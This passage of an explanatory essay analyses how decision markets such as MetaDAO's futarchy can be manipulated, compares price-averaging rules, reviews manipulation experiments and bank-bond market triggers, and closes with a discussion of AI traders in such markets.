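MetaDAO's markets don't have complete control over its decisions. According to its *Token Transparency Filing*, a group of key holders directed by its service provider, Organization Technology, can change the software and remove or cancel proposals that run into trouble. Any three of them can do this together. (The filing lists six members in one place and five in another.) Organization Technology receives up to $240,000 a month under a contract approved through the markets, so people who can cancel proposals have a stake in some of them. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually.

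### Buying a $1 million transfer

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) argues that an organisation like this needs someone who can reject proposals to be safe. In one of its examples, a consultant proposes that the organisation pay her own company $1 million for work it doesn't need. The organisation's token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. For the proposal to pass, the pass price must be 2% higher than the fail price, so she has to hold the pass price at $1.02, $0.04 above its fair value.

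If other traders sell her 10 million pass tokens, she loses 10 million × $0.04 = $400,000, but she receives $1 million, so she still gains $600,000. She needs $10.2 million to buy the tokens. If the proposal fails, she gets all of that back and loses only the cost of submitting the proposal.

Traders would have to sell more than 25 million tokens to make the attack unprofitable. If the $1 million payment accounts for the entire fall in value, the organisation is worth $50 million, and 25 million tokens is half the total supply. This result depends heavily on the required margin.

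| Required margin | Price she must defend | Loss per token | Selling at which she breaks even | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.02 | 50 million | 100% |
| 2% | $1.02 | $0.04 | 25 million | 50% |
| 3% | $1.03 | $0.05 | 20 million | 40% |
| 10% | $1.10 | $0.12 | 8.3 million | 17% |

A 10% margin is much safer, but it also blocks every proposal that would raise the organisation's value by 5%.

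Many holders won't sell their pass tokens even if they dislike the proposal, because selling means giving up their investment if the proposal passes. Someone who thinks a token is worth $1.50 won't sell it for $1.02 just because the proposal will cost her two cents.

A market can also let outsiders bet against the proposal, but a proposer can deter them by being vague. Suppose she asks for $750,000 for a deal with a secret partner. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad, in which case selling a million pass tokens would earn $26,000, and a 40% chance that the partner is valuable, in which case the same trade would lose $60,000. The expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't trade, even though the deal is probably bad.

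A proposer can also choose to do the promised work only if enough traders bet against her. Suppose she asks for $300,000 for work that will cost her $180,000, and the proposal's wording lets her avoid doing it. Each pass token she buys at $1.02 is worth $0.99 if she doesn't do the work, so she loses $0.03 per token. If traders sell her 4 million tokens, she loses $120,000 by not doing the work, which is less than the work would cost. If they sell her 10 million, she would lose $300,000, so she does the work and the tokens are worth what she paid.

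Threats work without any trading. A company that supplies a DAO with an important service could demand $500,000 for work worth $100,000 and threaten to leave if the proposal to pay it fails. If the threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965, the proposal passes at any pass price above about $0.984. It would therefore pass at $0.99, even though the DAO would have been better off with a reputation for refusing such demands.

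### The reply and some alternatives

A reader commented under the article that token holders would punish an organisation for approving such a transfer. The reader argued that an organisation that gives away 2% once will probably do so again, so its tokens should lose much more than 2% of their value. The reader described a request for an overpaid job at a project called Kleros, and estimated that approving it would have justified a discount of 5–10% instead of 1–2%.

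In the consultant's case, a 5% discount would lower the fair pass price to $0.95. Holding the price at $1.02 against sales of 10 million tokens would then cost her $700,000, and she would still make a profit. A 10% discount would raise the cost to $1.2 million, and she would lose money. The reply makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

The article's author answered that approving one proposal doesn't necessarily make the next more likely to pass, because the market judges each separately. Approval may only show that the organisation was already vulnerable. Holders who value their tokens far above the market price may also refuse to sell. The last point seems strongest, because the attack depends on how much people sell rather than how many disapprove.

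A gatekeeper can reject vague proposals and threats before trading starts, but could also approve a friend's proposal and block its rivals, so the organisation still has to trust the gatekeeper. *Votes as buy orders* instead suggests requiring people who vote for a decision to put up money to buy out those who object. In Hanson's *Futarchy Details*, proposers bid at auction for a limited number of slots, such as one a day or one a week, so that speculators have time to examine each proposal. Neither design would need anyone to judge a proposal's merits, but in the auction a consultant who expects to gain $600,000 could easily outbid an honest proposer.

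### News that arrives during the window

A proposer can also exploit news that arrives while people are trading. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of including promotion by a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it, so on average it loses $280,000. But if traders will learn before the decision whether the promotion is included, the proposal will pass mainly when the news is good. Pass tokens count only if the proposal passes, so traders price them as if good news were likely. In this example, that raises the price enough to reach the 2% margin.

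This would do little harm if the decision used the final price, which would reflect the news by then, but it can be a real problem when the decision uses an average. Suppose a token is worth $1.00 if a proposal fails. If the proposal passes, the token is worth $1.10 after good news, which has a 20% chance, and $0.98 after bad news. The news arrives at the end of the second day of a three-day window, and the margin is again 2%.

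Suppose pass tokens trade at $1.04 for the first two days. After good news, the average is $1.06 and the proposal passes. After bad news, the price drops to $0.98 and the average is exactly $1.02, so a few small trades decide the result. If the proposal passes in a quarter of the bad-news cases, approvals are split evenly between good and bad news. A pass token is then worth $1.04 on average, the price traders paid.

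The organisation approves a harmful proposal a quarter of the time after bad news, even though nobody has made a mistake or manipulated the price. A rule that used the final price would always reject the proposal. A proposer who wants her plan to pass therefore has a reason to leave something important unsettled until late in the window.

The underlying problem can arise even when the proposer is honest. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders have to price what an organisation will be worth if it approves a policy, not how much the policy will change its worth. For example, a company might approve an expensive new headquarters only when business is going well. Its shares would then be worth more after approval even if the building were a waste of money.

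The gatekeeper article proposes a random draw to deal with this. In most cases, the organisation would follow the market's recommendation but cancel all the trades. In the rest, it would choose at random and let the trades stand. Approval is then unrelated to the news in the cases where traders get paid. As with Chen and colleagues' method, the organisation has to make some decisions at random. Cancelling most trades also gives traders less reason to do research, unless the market increases the stakes in the rest.

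### Do other traders undo a manipulation?

Supporters of decision markets rely on traders like those who sold to Hawkins. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson expects people who try to influence a decision to attract others who profit by trading against them. (Hanson also advises MetaDAO in return for tokens.)

Some experiments have found that markets can withstand attempts to manipulate their prices. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, gave some traders in a laboratory a reason to push prices up. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices stayed about as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made 15 bets on two related markets for the 2000 US presidential election, and also studied historical attempts to manipulate election markets. They found that prices soon returned close to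 their earlier levels.

A much larger experiment found longer-lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025) placed random bets on Manifold, a prediction platform where people at the time traded with a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. They raised the price by five percentage points in about a third of 817 markets, lowered it by five in another third and left the rest alone. The table shows the gap between the markets they raised and those they lowered.

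| Time after the bet | Gap in percentage points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The markets were chosen at random, so the bets almost certainly caused the gap. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In the half with the most traders, other people reversed 33% of the price change within a week, compared with 17% in the other half. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, they reversed 47%, compared with 23% in the others, though this difference was less certain (p = 0.096). A forecast from elsewhere probably helps traders recognise a false price.

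The markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than about $2, so nobody could earn much by correcting the price. But in a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, they placed bets averaging $15.72 that moved prices by four points, and the changes again only partly reversed over six days.

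The results matter for averages, which work best against short-lived distortions. Earlier, raising a 30-day average from 55% to 60% cost 150*c* because the manipulator had to pay again each day. In a market like those on Manifold, a five-point push on day one would still raise the 30-day average by about 3.5 points, even if the manipulator did nothing more. The same push on day 30 would raise it by less than 0.2 points. **An average can therefore move the danger from the last day to the first.**

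This is a particular concern for MetaDAO, whose average covers only three days. Delphi Digital criticises it for giving the first day as much weight as the later ones, even though early trading may be thin. MetaDAO could start the average only after enough people have traded, or give later days more weight, but too much weight on the last day would bring back the problems of a hard close.

What traders know about one another may explain some of the differences between these results. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* studies a trader who profits if a market's price influences a decision. If everyone knows about her stake, the market can in many cases still reveal all the traders' information, because the other traders allow for her motive. If the others only suspect it and the stake is large, some information is lost, because she can pretend to be an ordinary trader. Everyone knew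 that Hawkins would benefit from the proposal, but nobody on Manifold could tell that Rasooly and Rozzi's bets were random. The grain agency should therefore require traders to disclose any interest in its decision, although a dishonest miller could still trade through a friend.

### Bank bonds that watch the share price

Economists have studied a similar problem in bank bonds. A *contingent convertible bond* turns into shares when the bank that issued it gets into trouble, which reduces the bank's debts. Most of these bonds convert based on accounting figures, which can be slow to show losses, so some economists have proposed using the bank's share price as the trigger instead.

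The share price depends on whether traders expect the bonds to convert. Suppose a bank has 10 shares and is worth $100 after it pays its other debts. It also owes $30 to holders of convertible bonds, which will turn into 10 new shares if the share price falls below $6. Each share is worth ($100 − $30) / 10 = $7 if the bonds don't convert and $100 / 20 = $5 if they do.

The share price is $7 if traders expect the bonds not to convert and $5 if they expect conversion. Either expectation turns out to be correct, as in a bank run. Conversion would give bondholders shares worth $50 instead of a $30 payment, so they have a reason to push the price below $6.

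Making conversion less generous can cause the opposite problem, where no share price is consistent with the decision it leads to. Suppose the bonds convert into only 2.5 new shares, and the trigger is $7.50. Each share is worth $8 with conversion and $7 without it. At a price of $7, the bonds would convert and each share would be worth $8, but at a price of $8, they wouldn't convert and each share would be worth $7.

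Sundaresan and Wang analysed both problems in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015). They found that there is generally a single correct price only if conversion at the trigger transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. In the first example, the bonds would have to convert into five shares, worth $30 at a price of $6, so bondholders would gain nothing from conversion at that price. Conversion without a transfer is hard to arrange for a real bank, partly because the bank's value can drop suddenly to well below the trigger.

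Calomiris and Herring (2013) proposed a trigger based on a 90-day moving average of a market measure of the bank's capital, partly to prevent brief manipulation. If someone pushed the share price from $7 to $5 for one day, a 90-day average of the price would fall by only about two cents. But averaging doesn't remove the second equilibrium, because the price can stay at $5 for all 90 days if everyone expects the bonds to convert.

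Averaging also delays help. If the share price dropped from $10 to $4 and stayed there, a 90-day average would take about 60 trading days to reach $6, and a bank can fail much faster than that.

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2014) tested price triggers with human traders in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*. They compared automatic conversion at a fixed price with conversion by regulators who watched the price. Both led to inefficient trading and mistaken conversions, so replacing an automatic threshold with human judgment doesn't solve the problem if traders try to predict the human's decision.

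### AI traders

AI traders could provide the attention that small decision markets lack. One system could examine hundreds of proposals and bet against a suspicious price at any hour. ETHGlobal, which runs programming contests, lists a prototype in which models such as Claude and Gemini forecast what will happen if a proposal passes and if it fails. The models trade on both forecasts, and the option with the better average price wins without a human vote. The prototype's design is not evidence that AI systems running a decision market can resist manipulation.

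Automated trading alone doesn't prevent price manipulation. Bots did much of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, and many looked for mispriced contracts, but the false prices still lasted for weeks. Those bots were active in 2023 and 2024, so current AI systems might do much better. But they would also need enough money to move the price back and enough expected profit to make the trade worthwhile.

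How well traders correct a manipulated price may depend more on how much they learn from the price than on how clever they are. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After a manipulation moved the price by five points, the traders reversed about 40% of the change. With 61 traders, they reversed more of it, and faster. But when every trader adopted the market price as her own belief, they reversed none of it. An AI system that searches for existing forecasts could have the same problem, because it would treat the manipulated price as evidence. Adding copies of the same model wouldn't help much, because a planted report could mislead all of them.

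Before letting AI traders influence a real decision, the agency could repeat Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment in practice markets, pushing some prices up or down at random and measuring how quickly the AI systems correct them. It should also require some of the systems to submit a forecast before they see any prices, so that at least part of the market doesn't depend on prices that someone may have distorted.
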